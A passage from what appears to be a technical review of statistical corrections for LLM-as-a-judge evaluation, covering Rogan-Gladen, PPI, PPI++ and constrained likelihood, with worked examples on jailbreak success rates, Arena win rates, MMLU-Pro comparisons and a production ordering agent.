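In the example, this averages 40% − 23.3%, or 16.7%. In a real case, the judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 misses on what must have been 200 labelled items. Its net bias was therefore −4 points, and PPI would add 4 points to its rate. The labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have influenced their answers. If so, the labels miss some of the judge's errors, and no correction method can account for them, so labellers should not see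 the verdicts.

PPI is unbiased even with a useless judge, but it can be less precise than using the human labels alone. With 200 human-labelled responses and 800 that have only judge labels, its variance has two parts. The judge's rate on the 800 contributes 0.24 / 800, or 0.00030. The estimated bias contributes the variance of the difference between the judge and human labels, divided by 200. The labels differ on 26.7% of responses, so the variance of the difference is 0.267 minus the square of the average bias, or 0.212, and this part contributes 0.00106. Together the two parts give a margin of error of ±7.2 points, compared with ±5.2 from the human labels alone.

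PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ = human rate on the labelled responses + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled − judge's rate on the labelled).

This estimate equals the human estimate when λ = 0 and the PPI estimate when λ = 1. The judge's verdicts help show whether the labelled sample was unusual. Suppose that people find 36 of the 200 labelled responses harmful (18%), and that the judge flags 43% of those 200 but only 39.25% of the other 800. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many harmful responses. PPI subtracts the full difference of 3.75 percentage points and gives 14.25%. PPI++ with λ = 0.28 gives 18% − 0.28 × 3.75 points, or about 17%.

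*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the weight with the lowest variance. For n unlabelled and m labelled responses, it is

λ = [n / (n + m)] × [θ(1 − θ) × J / (p(1 − p))],

which is 0.8 × 0.347, or 0.28, in the example. In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the data. With the best weight,

variance = [θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)],

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the human and judge labels:

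ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

In the example, ρ² is 0.36 × 0.139 / 0.24, or 0.208, so the variance is 0.000694 × (1 − 0.208 × 0.8), or 0.000579. The 800 judge labels therefore narrow the interval from ±5.2 points to ±4.7 points, about as much as 40 more human labels would.

As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the estimate from the human labels alone. For the weak judge that produced a Rogan-Gladen interval of ±44 points, the PPI++ interval is ±5.1 points.

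The same correction applies to a win rate, with "people prefer model A" in place of "harmful". When raters could reasonably choose different labels for the same item, the corrected rate still depends on the labelling procedure.

### Conditional calibration and precision-corrected ASR

Another way to use random labels is to ask how often each verdict is right. The conditional calibration estimator takes the precision of the judge's flags and the harmful share of the unflagged responses, and weights the two by how often the judge gives each verdict:

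θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × (harmful share of unflagged responses).

In the example, 37.5% of flagged responses are harmful (the judge's precision), as are 2.8% of unflagged responses. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.028 = 15.0% + 1.7%, which is again 16.7%. For yes-or-no labels, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. It also extends to judges that give scores, by using the average human label at each score. PPI++ applies one weight to the whole scale, so it is less precise when the chance of a positive human label does not rise linearly with the judge's score.

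Some jailbreak researchers use only the first half of this formula. Gao recommends reporting

corrected ASR ≈ reported ASR × precision,

and *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the same correction to re-rank attacks. Precision is θ × sensitivity / p, so multiplying it by p gives

reported ASR × precision = θ × sensitivity.

The product is the share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged. It leaves out successes the judge missed, so in the example it gives 15% instead of 16.7%.

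The size of that omission depends on sensitivity. On Gao's set, where the true ASR was about 45%, the correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true rate. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers the rate from 36%, which was already too low, to 29%. Since precision cannot exceed 1, the correction cannot raise an ASR. Gao says that it does not fix low recall and proposes it for judges that flag too much. Dividing the corrected rate by sensitivity would recover θ, but measuring sensitivity requires human labels on some unflagged responses.

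When an ASR counts goals, multiplying it by the precision of single flags can also underestimate the true rate, because a goal with several flagged responses counts as a success if any of them is harmful. At a precision of 22%, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one is right, if their errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. Ten flags on near-copies of one answer would give much less confidence.

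### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates θ, sensitivity and specificity together, by finding the values that make all the observed labels most probable. Each labelled response belongs to one of four groups, and each unlabelled response is either flagged or not. Write n₁₁ for the number that people call harmful and the judge flags, n₁₀ for harmful and unflagged, n₀₁ for harmless and flagged, and n₀₀ for harmless and unflagged. If the judge flags k of the n unlabelled responses, the logarithm of the likelihood is

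n₁₁ log(θ × sensitivity) + n₁₀ log(θ × (1 − sensitivity)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ) × specificity) + k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p),

with p given by the misclassification formula. Without further restrictions, the result is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, first posted in April 2026) adds limits on the judge's error rates. The method calculates a 75% credible interval for sensitivity and another for the false positive rate from the human-labelled set, and searches only within those intervals. Suppose 200 random labels include 33 harmful responses, of which the judge flags 30, and 167 harmless ones, of which it flags 50. The search is then limited to sensitivities between about 82% and 94% and false positive rates between about 26% and 34%. The intervals narrow as more responses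 are labelled.

A simpler case, with error rates fixed at single values, shows what limits like these could gain or lose. If the values are exactly right,

variance = [θ(1 − θ)/m] / [1 + (n/m) × ρ²],

which gives ±3.8 points in the example, down from ±4.7. If they are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data cannot remove. By Shen and colleagues' formula, setting the false positive rate one point too high lowers the estimated ASR by about 0.6 points, while setting sensitivity one point too high lowers it by about 0.1. Fixing the false positive rate reduces the mean squared error in this example only if the chosen value is within about 2 points of the truth. For rare attributes, the false positive rate is the one to get right.

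Shen and colleagues' theory does not cover the method as they use it. Their limits are intervals computed from the same labels they use in the likelihood, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not account for using the labels twice. The limits add no outside information about the judge, so any gain comes from accepting a little bias in exchange for less variance.

### What must stay the same

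Rogan-Gladen compares poorly with PPI++ when people label a random sample of the responses under evaluation. Its advantage is that the calibration set can have a different true rate from those responses, because sensitivity and specificity, unlike precision and the average bias, do not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless responses.

Suppose a team applies each estimator to the 1,000 responses using a calibration set in which half the responses are harmful, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the 1,000 responses. The correct rate is still 16.7%.

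| Estimator | What must match in the two sets | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 16.7% |
| PPI | Average bias | 30% |
| Reported ASR × precision | Precision | 30% |
| Conditional calibration | Precision, and the harmful share of unflagged responses | 37.5% |
| PPI++ | The true rate and the judge's error rates | about 40% |

PPI, for example, subtracts the judge's 10-point bias on the half-harmful set instead of 23 points. Constrained maximum likelihood has the same requirements as PPI++ because it assumes one θ for both sets. In practice, the way to make everything in the middle column match is to sample randomly from the responses under evaluation.

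The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such protection when the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the evaluated responses. An error in the assumed specificity shifts the estimate by (1 − θ)/J times the size of the error, or 1.4 times in the example. If specificity were 0.8 on the evaluated responses but 0.7 in the calibration set, the judge would flag 31.7% of responses, and the correction would reduce this to 2.8%.

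The HarmBench classifier is a more extreme example, because its error rates on Gao's set were so different from those on the responses of Wan and colleagues. On the latter, the classifier's ASR was 3.2% and the human rate was 4.6%. Correcting the 3.2% with the error rates from Gao's set gives −16%, which is much further from the human rate than the raw rate was.

Dividing the outputs into groups can help if the judge's errors depend on something observable. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then correcting each group's rate and combining the results. Shen and colleagues divide responses by the judge's confidence. Either way, each group needs enough labels of its own.

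Evaluators comparing several models may be tempted to reuse one calibration set, since a separate set for each model multiplies the labelling work. When they apply the same error rates to two models, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. This recovers the true difference if the judge's error rates really are the same on both models, but otherwise it magnifies the false gap created by the judge's errors. In the earlier example, two systems with the same true ASR had reported ASRs of 46% and 60%. J is 0.6 for both, so the correction would widen the gap from 14 points to 23.

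PPI++ remains sensitive to a low J when one model's labels are reused for another. Fiedler considers calibrating on model C and estimating the rate for model A as θ_C + λ(p_A − p_C), where θ is the true rate and p is the judge's rate. If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, p_A − p_C = J × (θ_A − θ_C), so the estimate is right only when λ = 1/J. With that value, it is the Rogan-Gladen estimator and is just as sensitive to a low J. When the models answer the same prompts, Fiedler calculates intervals by resampling the prompts in pairs, which accounts for their shared difficulty.

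### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

An evaluator with a fixed labelling budget can calibrate a judge or label the evaluated responses directly. Lee and colleagues compare Rogan-Gladen with human labels alone, for random labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. In large samples the corrected judge has the lower variance when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / J².

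This is equivalent to requiring ρ² to be at least one half. The variance of the judge's labels, p(1 − p), is the sum of J² × θ(1 − θ), which reflects real differences between harmful and harmless responses, and the expression in square brackets, which is noise. The condition requires the first part to be at least as large as the second. In the example, the two parts are 0.05 and 0.19, so the condition fails by a wide margin and human labels are the better choice.

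If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4% for Rogan-Gladen to outperform human labels at some true rate. At exactly 85.4%, it matches them only when the true rate is 50%. With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it outperforms human labels for true rates between 17% and 83%, and with 95%, between 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 1%, both must be about 99%.

In large samples, PPI++ with a good estimate of λ does at least as well as the human labels alone, but the number of labels it can save is limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ if it uses only the labels and not the content of the prompts. Even with unlimited judge labels, such a method is at most as precise as using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone. In the example this factor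 is 1.26, so an interval of ±2 points would take about 1,330 human labels alone, or about 1,060 with unlimited judge labels.

They then consider a model that may be better than its judge, assuming that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. They prove that ρ² is then at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

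Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right on 90 of the 100. The most useful such judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. All 80 answers it accepts are correct, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Without the verdict, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With it, the variance is 0.25 for the 20 rejected answers and zero for the 80 accepted ones, an average of 0.05. The judge therefore makes each label as useful as 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. In general, when the judge's accuracy equals the model's score, the best possible factor is twice that score, so it approaches two only for a nearly perfect model.

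Correction is also most needed when the judge is weak. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Two better models correctly answer every question the judge gets right. The first has 90% accuracy and matches the judge on the 80% of questions both get right and the 10% both get wrong, so it scores 90%. The second has 95% accuracy and matches on 80% and 5%, so it scores 85%. Every further improvement lowers the score because it occurs on a question the judge gets wrong.

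The theorem can still apply to safety tests, although comparing a judge's ability with a model's is less natural there because refusing a request and recognising harm are different tasks. It applies whenever the judge's errors are at least as common as the rarer label and its agreement is at least 50%. If the true ASR is 5%, for example, a judge with 93% agreement cannot double the value of the human labels. For a win rate of 50% and a judge with equal errors in both directions, ρ² is (2 × accuracy − 1)². A judge with 80% accuracy therefore makes human labels worth at most 1.6 times as much, and one with 90% accuracy at most 2.8 times.

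High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 5.3% of responses are harmful and a judge flags a random 5.3%, it has no bias and agrees with people 90% of the time. Its verdicts contain no information about which responses are harmful, so ρ² is zero. An evaluator who knew that the bias was zero could use the judge's rate directly, but learning this takes as many human labels as measuring the ASR.

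The limit of two has exceptions. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. Such larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. Having the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no also helps, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit of two for PPI++ with these scores if the judge's probabilities, after recalibration, are no more accurate on average than the model is. Sampling separately from easy and hard groups of prompts can save somewhat more labels because that condition may fail within a group, though each group still has its own limit of 1/(1 − ρ²).

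## How well the corrections work in tests

Researchers can test a correction on a dataset that already has a human label for every output. They hide most of the labels, apply the correction, and check whether it recovers the rate that the full set of labels gives. Three recent studies draw the calibration set at random from the outputs they then evaluate, or simulate doing so. Random sampling guarantees the property each correction relies on, so these studies mostly measure how noisy the corrections are. Fiedler measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another model's answers, with far worse results.

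### When the calibration set matches

Lee and colleagues also tested a correction in the simulation described earlier, where intervals around the raw rate almost always missed the true rate. With a calibration set of 200 outputs, the adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true rate in about 95% of the 10,000 runs at every true rate they tried. The result held for three other judges and for 500 calibration labels.

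They then tested the correction on real votes for the six Chatbot Arena models mentioned earlier, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of a model's contests for calibration and the other 90% for evaluation. The correction moved the average bias towards zero for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

The intervals were 0.178 to 0.267 wide, or roughly ±9 to ±13 percentage points. That is too wide to show whether GPT-4, with a human-judged win rate of 85.0%, is better than Claude v1, with 78.6%.

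The same noise can spoil a ranking. The table shows how often each judge's win rates put all six models in the human order.

| Judge | Share of contests used for calibration | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw order was already nearly right, presumably because its errors were similar for all six models. Correcting each model separately added separate noise to each win rate and shuffled the close pairs. With four times as many calibration labels, the correction helped. (The raw figure fell to 61% because fewer contests remained for evaluation.)

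More categories make the noise worse. In another simulation, a judge sorted 1,000 papers into six review scores and favoured the middle of the scale. It put about 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction brought the average over ten runs down to about 265. For "weak reject", where 300 belonged, the correction moved the average from 322 to 280, which was almost as far off in the other direction. The corrected counts varied two to five times as much from run to run as the raw ones.

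### Correction against human labels alone

A corrected interval can have the right coverage and still be wider than one from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Arena contests that involved the model Alpaca-13B. None of the seven met the condition for Rogan-Gladen to beat direct labelling, although Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it when they estimated GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval. They conclude that whether Rogan-Gladen beats direct labelling depends on the task as well as the judge.

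Disagreement among voters may be part of the reason, since each Arena contest has a single vote. If two people agree on about 80% of contests and the true win rate is 50%, even a second human voter acting as the judge would have a ρ² of only about 0.36, below the required one half.

### Rogan-Gladen against PPI++

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the methods on simulated judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. A random 20, 100 or 200 of the 2,000 outputs had human labels. PPI++ and an equivalent estimator gave the shortest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones. With 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased, because it estimates sensitivity from only two or three positive outputs when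 the true rate is low.

The paper then uses Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals, with 414 to 494 contests per pair. Opus 4's win rate in the human votes was close to 50% against each rival. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the contests kept their human labels. The table summarises the 90% intervals over 1,000 splits.

| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the human win rate |
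|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | not reported | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the pair and judge |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 | about 90% |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that covers at least three quarters of all possible win rates is useless in practice. PPI++ is clearly better, but the test doesn't compare it with using the human labels alone. Only 41 to 49 contests per pair had human labels, and the usual formula for that many labels gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges therefore seem to have added no precision. Their estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so theory would predict only a small gain, and with so few labels, the noise in estimating λ may have cancelled it.

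PPI++ also has room for improvement when judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. In a simulation with a three-point rating, all the corrections kept their coverage, but methods that estimated the average human score separately at each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relation between rating and quality was not linear.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen and colleagues tested their constrained method on two main datasets. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, they estimated how often a very small language model misclassified comments. They flagged a comment when a larger model disagreed with the small one. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often the chat model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Their baselines included Rogan-Gladen, PPI++, a stratified version of PPI++, and maximum likelihood without the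 constraints.

The constrained method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all responses as one group. An unbiased estimator would need about 10% more human labels to improve by that much. The version that divides responses into three equal groups by the judge's confidence, and assigns more of the human labels to groups where the judge was unsure, did better. Its error was up to 23% lower on Jigsaw and up to about 30% lower on SafeRLHF, the latter equivalent to adding roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

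These savings are useful, but they are based on squared error. The tests did not check how often an interval around the constrained estimate contains the true rate, which anyone publishing an error bar needs to know. The calibration labels also came from the same model and dataset as the outputs under evaluation.

### One calibration set for two models

Fiedler tested reusing one model's labels for another on the MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, in four subjects. The test treated Qwen as the established model with existing labels and Gemma as the new model with none. It used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for evaluation.

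Shared Rogan-Gladen applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models. Separate Rogan-Gladen used the judge's error rates on each model's answers, which took twice as many labels. PPI++ used labels for both models' answers on half of the calibration questions, so it used the same total number of labels as the shared version. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

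| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
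| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

In all eight rows, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw difference is. Its average error is about 15 points, compared with 7 for the raw difference and 4 for PPI++. The rows are not independent, because they involve the same two models and each subject appears twice, but the pattern has a simple algebraic cause.

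### Why the biology result reversed

Youden's J was very different for the two models.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) |

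The measured accuracy is a straight line in the true accuracy, and J is its slope. With Mistral Large's error rates on biology, the two lines are

Gemma's measured accuracy = 65.2% + 0.09 × true accuracy

Qwen's measured accuracy = 60.5% + 0.38 × true accuracy.

Gemma would score only about 75% even if it answered every question correctly. Qwen would reach the same score by answering about 37% of the questions correctly. Comparing the raw scores therefore gives very little information about which model knows more biology.

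Shared calibration uses Qwen's line for both models. It treats the whole measured gap of −12.7 points as a difference in accuracy and divides it by 0.38 to undo the shrinkage, which gives −33 points (95% interval −49 to −19). Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign, so this correction cannot fix a comparison in which the judge ranked the models in the wrong order.

Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large each rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers. Because the two judges come from different companies, the cause probably lies in how Gemma 3 wrote its answers. The judges received only the reasoning, so they could have rejected correct answers whose reasoning was thin, but Fiedler does not examine whether they did.

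Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. Because the correction divides by J, which was only 0.09, the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%, and the interval for its lead ran from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen but overestimated the lead. Even with labels for both models on every calibration question, it estimated a lead of 14.2 points, with an interval of 9.0 to 19.5 that excludes the true value of 4.8. Fiedler links this to the judge's poor quality. More specifically, the published error rates imply that the random split was somewhat unlucky. Gemma answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points, so human labels alone would have missed by nearly as much. A good judge could have shown that the calibration questions were unusual, but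 this one moved the estimate slightly further from the true lead.

### How a near-tie became a confident difference

The two models had almost the same scores in mathematics, 73.8% and 73.5%, and the judges were much better there. The intervals for the difference in J all included zero, so the diagnostics looked acceptable. But the shared correction estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge (interval 3.0 to 15.6) and 5.7 points behind with Gemma 4 31B as the judge (1.0 to 10.6).

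When a team applies Qwen's error rates to Gemma, the error in Gemma's corrected accuracy is

[θ × (sensitivity on Gemma − sensitivity on Qwen) − (1 − θ) × (specificity on Gemma − specificity on Qwen)] / J on Qwen,

where θ is Gemma's true accuracy. Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity were each 6 points lower on Gemma. The lower sensitivity took 4.4 points off Gemma's measured score, and the lower specificity added 1.6 back. Dividing the remaining −2.9 points by 0.52 gives −5.5. The actual error was −7.0, and Fiedler attributes the rest to noise in the calibration set.

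An interval that includes zero does not show that a difference is small. The one for Mistral Large in mathematics reaches −0.25, which is large enough to invalidate a comparison between similar models. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 3,100 labelled answers from each model, and the subject has only 1,290 usable questions. Showing that two models can safely share a calibration set can therefore require more labels than labelling every answer from both. Checking each error rate separately is more likely to reveal a difference. The 6-point gap in Mistral Large's sensitivity had an interval of 2.1 to 9.9 points, which excludes zero, so this check would have flagged it. Even this check would not have flagged Gemma 4 31B.

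Fiedler's simulations show the same mechanism. The true gap between the models was 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal. When J was 0.3 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, shared Rogan-Gladen had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw comparison. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its nominal coverage throughout. Much smaller mismatches in J can also cause substantial bias. If the second model is 75% accurate and J is 0.30 on the first model and 0.35 on the second, the formula implies that sharing the first model's error rates adds about 4 points to the estimated gap.

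### Two kinds of shift

Lee and colleagues report that Rogan-Gladen is robust to a shift between the calibration set and the evaluated outputs, which seems to contradict these results. In their simulation, the true rate was always 50% in the evaluated outputs and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections did not. PPI's error, calculated from the formulas, is 10 points at either extreme.

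That simulation varies the share of positive outputs and keeps the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed. In Fiedler's biology test, the two models' true rates differed by only 5 points, while the judge's sensitivity differed by 24 points between them. Rogan-Gladen can handle a change in the true rate but not a change in sensitivity, so the two results don't conflict. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can fail if response length, response style or prompt type affects the judge. Their Arena test gave each model its own calibration contests, so it provides no evidence that models can share them.

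The choice of method should depend on which shift is more likely. Rogan-Gladen suits a calibration set that a team has balanced between harmful and harmless responses, if the responses come from the model under test and the mix of response types within each group is the same as in the test data. A new model or attack can change the kinds of responses as well as the share that are harmful, which makes the assumption of fixed error rates hard to defend. None of these tests used jailbreak attacks, but the HarmBench classifier's error rates varied between labelled sets by far more than the differences that caused problems in the mathematics tests.

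### Designing and reporting a comparison

The safest design is to have people label a random sample of each model's or each attack's outputs. This need not take more labels than sharing one labeled set. In Fiedler's test, PPI++ with the same number of labels split between the two models came closer to the truth in seven of the eight comparisons. Its intervals were still about ±7 to ±9 points, so a team that cares about a gap of two or three points needs many more labels or should not try to rank the models.

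Teams should report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and the difference in J between models. They should also state which correction they used, how many human labels they had, and whether the models shared those labels. With this information, a reader can tell whether a wide interval comes from a poor judge or a small calibration set, and can redo the correction with another method.

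When two models answer the same questions, the interval for their difference should preserve the pairing, as Fiedler's resampling does. For example, if two models are each right on about 75% of 1,000 questions, an interval that treats their results as independent is about ±3.8 points. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval is ±2.7 points. Fiedler also averaged Mistral Large's five verdicts on each answer before estimating λ for PPI++, because counting them as five separate questions would have given the judge too much weight.

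Poor diagnostics are a reason to claim less, and Fiedler warns against then picking whichever estimator gives the most welcome answer. A defensible report on biology would state that Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma carried little or no information (J of 0.09, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.25) and that the human labels favoured Gemma by an uncertain margin. For mathematics, it would state that the evaluation found no clear difference and that a gap much larger than 5 points is unlikely.

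## Judge-based rates in deployed systems and recent studies

The tests above used datasets with a human label for every output. Teams that run judges on products or in new experiments usually have far fewer human labels, and sometimes none.

### A failure rate of zero

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a production agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The test conversations came from a program rather than real customers and were weighted towards complicated cases such as dietary restrictions and cancellations. A built-in judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate pass-or-fail gate produced the official failure rate.

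For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and the actions the agent took, and recorded a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred across conversations, types of scenario or languages. In one batch, the automated system had captured two of the nine patterns the analyst found, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). Recall across all batches pooled was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while the analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects.

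That zero is little evidence of whether a language model can recognise defects, because the gate does not use the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no reply or breaks a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. Of those notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The rubric has no category for such problems, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice.

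Zhang and colleagues propose letting the judge's notes trigger failures, which could instead overstate the defect rate. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%). The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of conversations. If the 80 are typical, at most about a third of the conversations with notes had a real defect, and failing every conversation with a note would give a rate nearly three times the human one.

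The Rogan-Gladen correction can't give a useful estimate from a reported rate of zero, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative for any positive J. For a gate that cannot react to quality defects, sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. Without human labels to measure sensitivity, a reported zero is compatible with any true rate. If people had shown that the gate catches half of all defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would put the true rate below about 6%.

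For a gate that does flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They warn that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because they had not measured specificity and their recall of about 20% is the share of defect patterns caught, while the formula requires the share of defective turns caught. The two shares can differ greatly in either direction. If nine patterns produce 100 defective turns, 90 of them from a single pattern, a gate that catches only those 90 has a pattern-level recall of 11% and a turn-level recall of 90%. A gate that catches one turn from each pattern has a pattern-level recall of 100% and a turn-level recall of 9%.

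They estimate that a proper calibration would take about 200 labelled turns. If half of those were defective and the gate caught 20% of the defective ones, the interval for its sensitivity would be about ±8 points. With perfect specificity, a reported defect rate of 10% would then imply a true rate between 36% and 82%. Labelling 200 turns drawn at random would estimate the true rate directly, to within ±7 points.

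### A full correction in a study of peer review

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of matching criticisms mentioned earlier, did collect calibration labels. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms from 82 papers. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and rejected 91 of 94 non-matching ones. The correction is therefore

true rate = (reported rate − 0.032) / 0.840.

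After correction, a reported rate of 5% becomes 0.018 / 0.840, or about 2.1%, and more than half of the reported matches would be false. The table shows the study's actual rates.

| Who wrote the two criticisms | Reported | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

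The intervals come from a clustered bootstrap, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data. Each round draws 82 papers at random with replacement and pools all their pairs to get a new reported rate. It then draws a new sensitivity, as if the judge had been tested on another 70 matching pairs, and a new specificity, as if on another 94 non-matching ones, and applies the formula. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap draws whole papers because pairs from the same paper are not independent. If a criticism is obvious, several reviewers will make it, and many pairs will match at once.

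Much of the uncertainty comes from the three false positives. If GPT-5.4 had made only one, the corrected rate for two humans would be 5.7%, and with five it would be 0.8%. The bootstrap accounts for this chance variation, but it assumes that the calibration pairs resemble the pairs under study. The researchers built the calibration set from scientists' comments about which points only one AI reviewer had raised, rather than by random sampling, and it contains no pairs written by two humans.

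The non-matching calibration pairs may also be unusually hard. In 27 of the 94 (29%), both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper, compared with about 9% of non-matching pairs from two humans. If all three false positives were among those 27, the false positive rate for human pairs would be about 1%, and the corrected overlap between human reviewers would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%. The study reports that AI reviewers overlap roughly six times as much as humans do. The finding that they overlap more still holds, but on these assumptions the ratio would be under four, close to the uncorrected ratio of 3.5.

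### What zero observed misses can rule out

Many papers check a judge on a small sample and then report its raw rates. A judge can miss none of the successes in that sample and still miss some elsewhere. If a judge misses a fraction m of true positives, the chance of seeing no misses among n of them is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Zero misses among n true positives therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Here n is the number of outputs that people labeled positive, which can be much smaller than the size of the validation sample.

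*SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) used a judge to decide whether attacks on computer-using agents had succeeded. People who could not see the judge's verdicts checked 100 randomly selected runs and found 32 successes. The judge had flagged all 32, along with 4 of the 68 failures. Because the sample contained only 32 successes, the judge's true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%.

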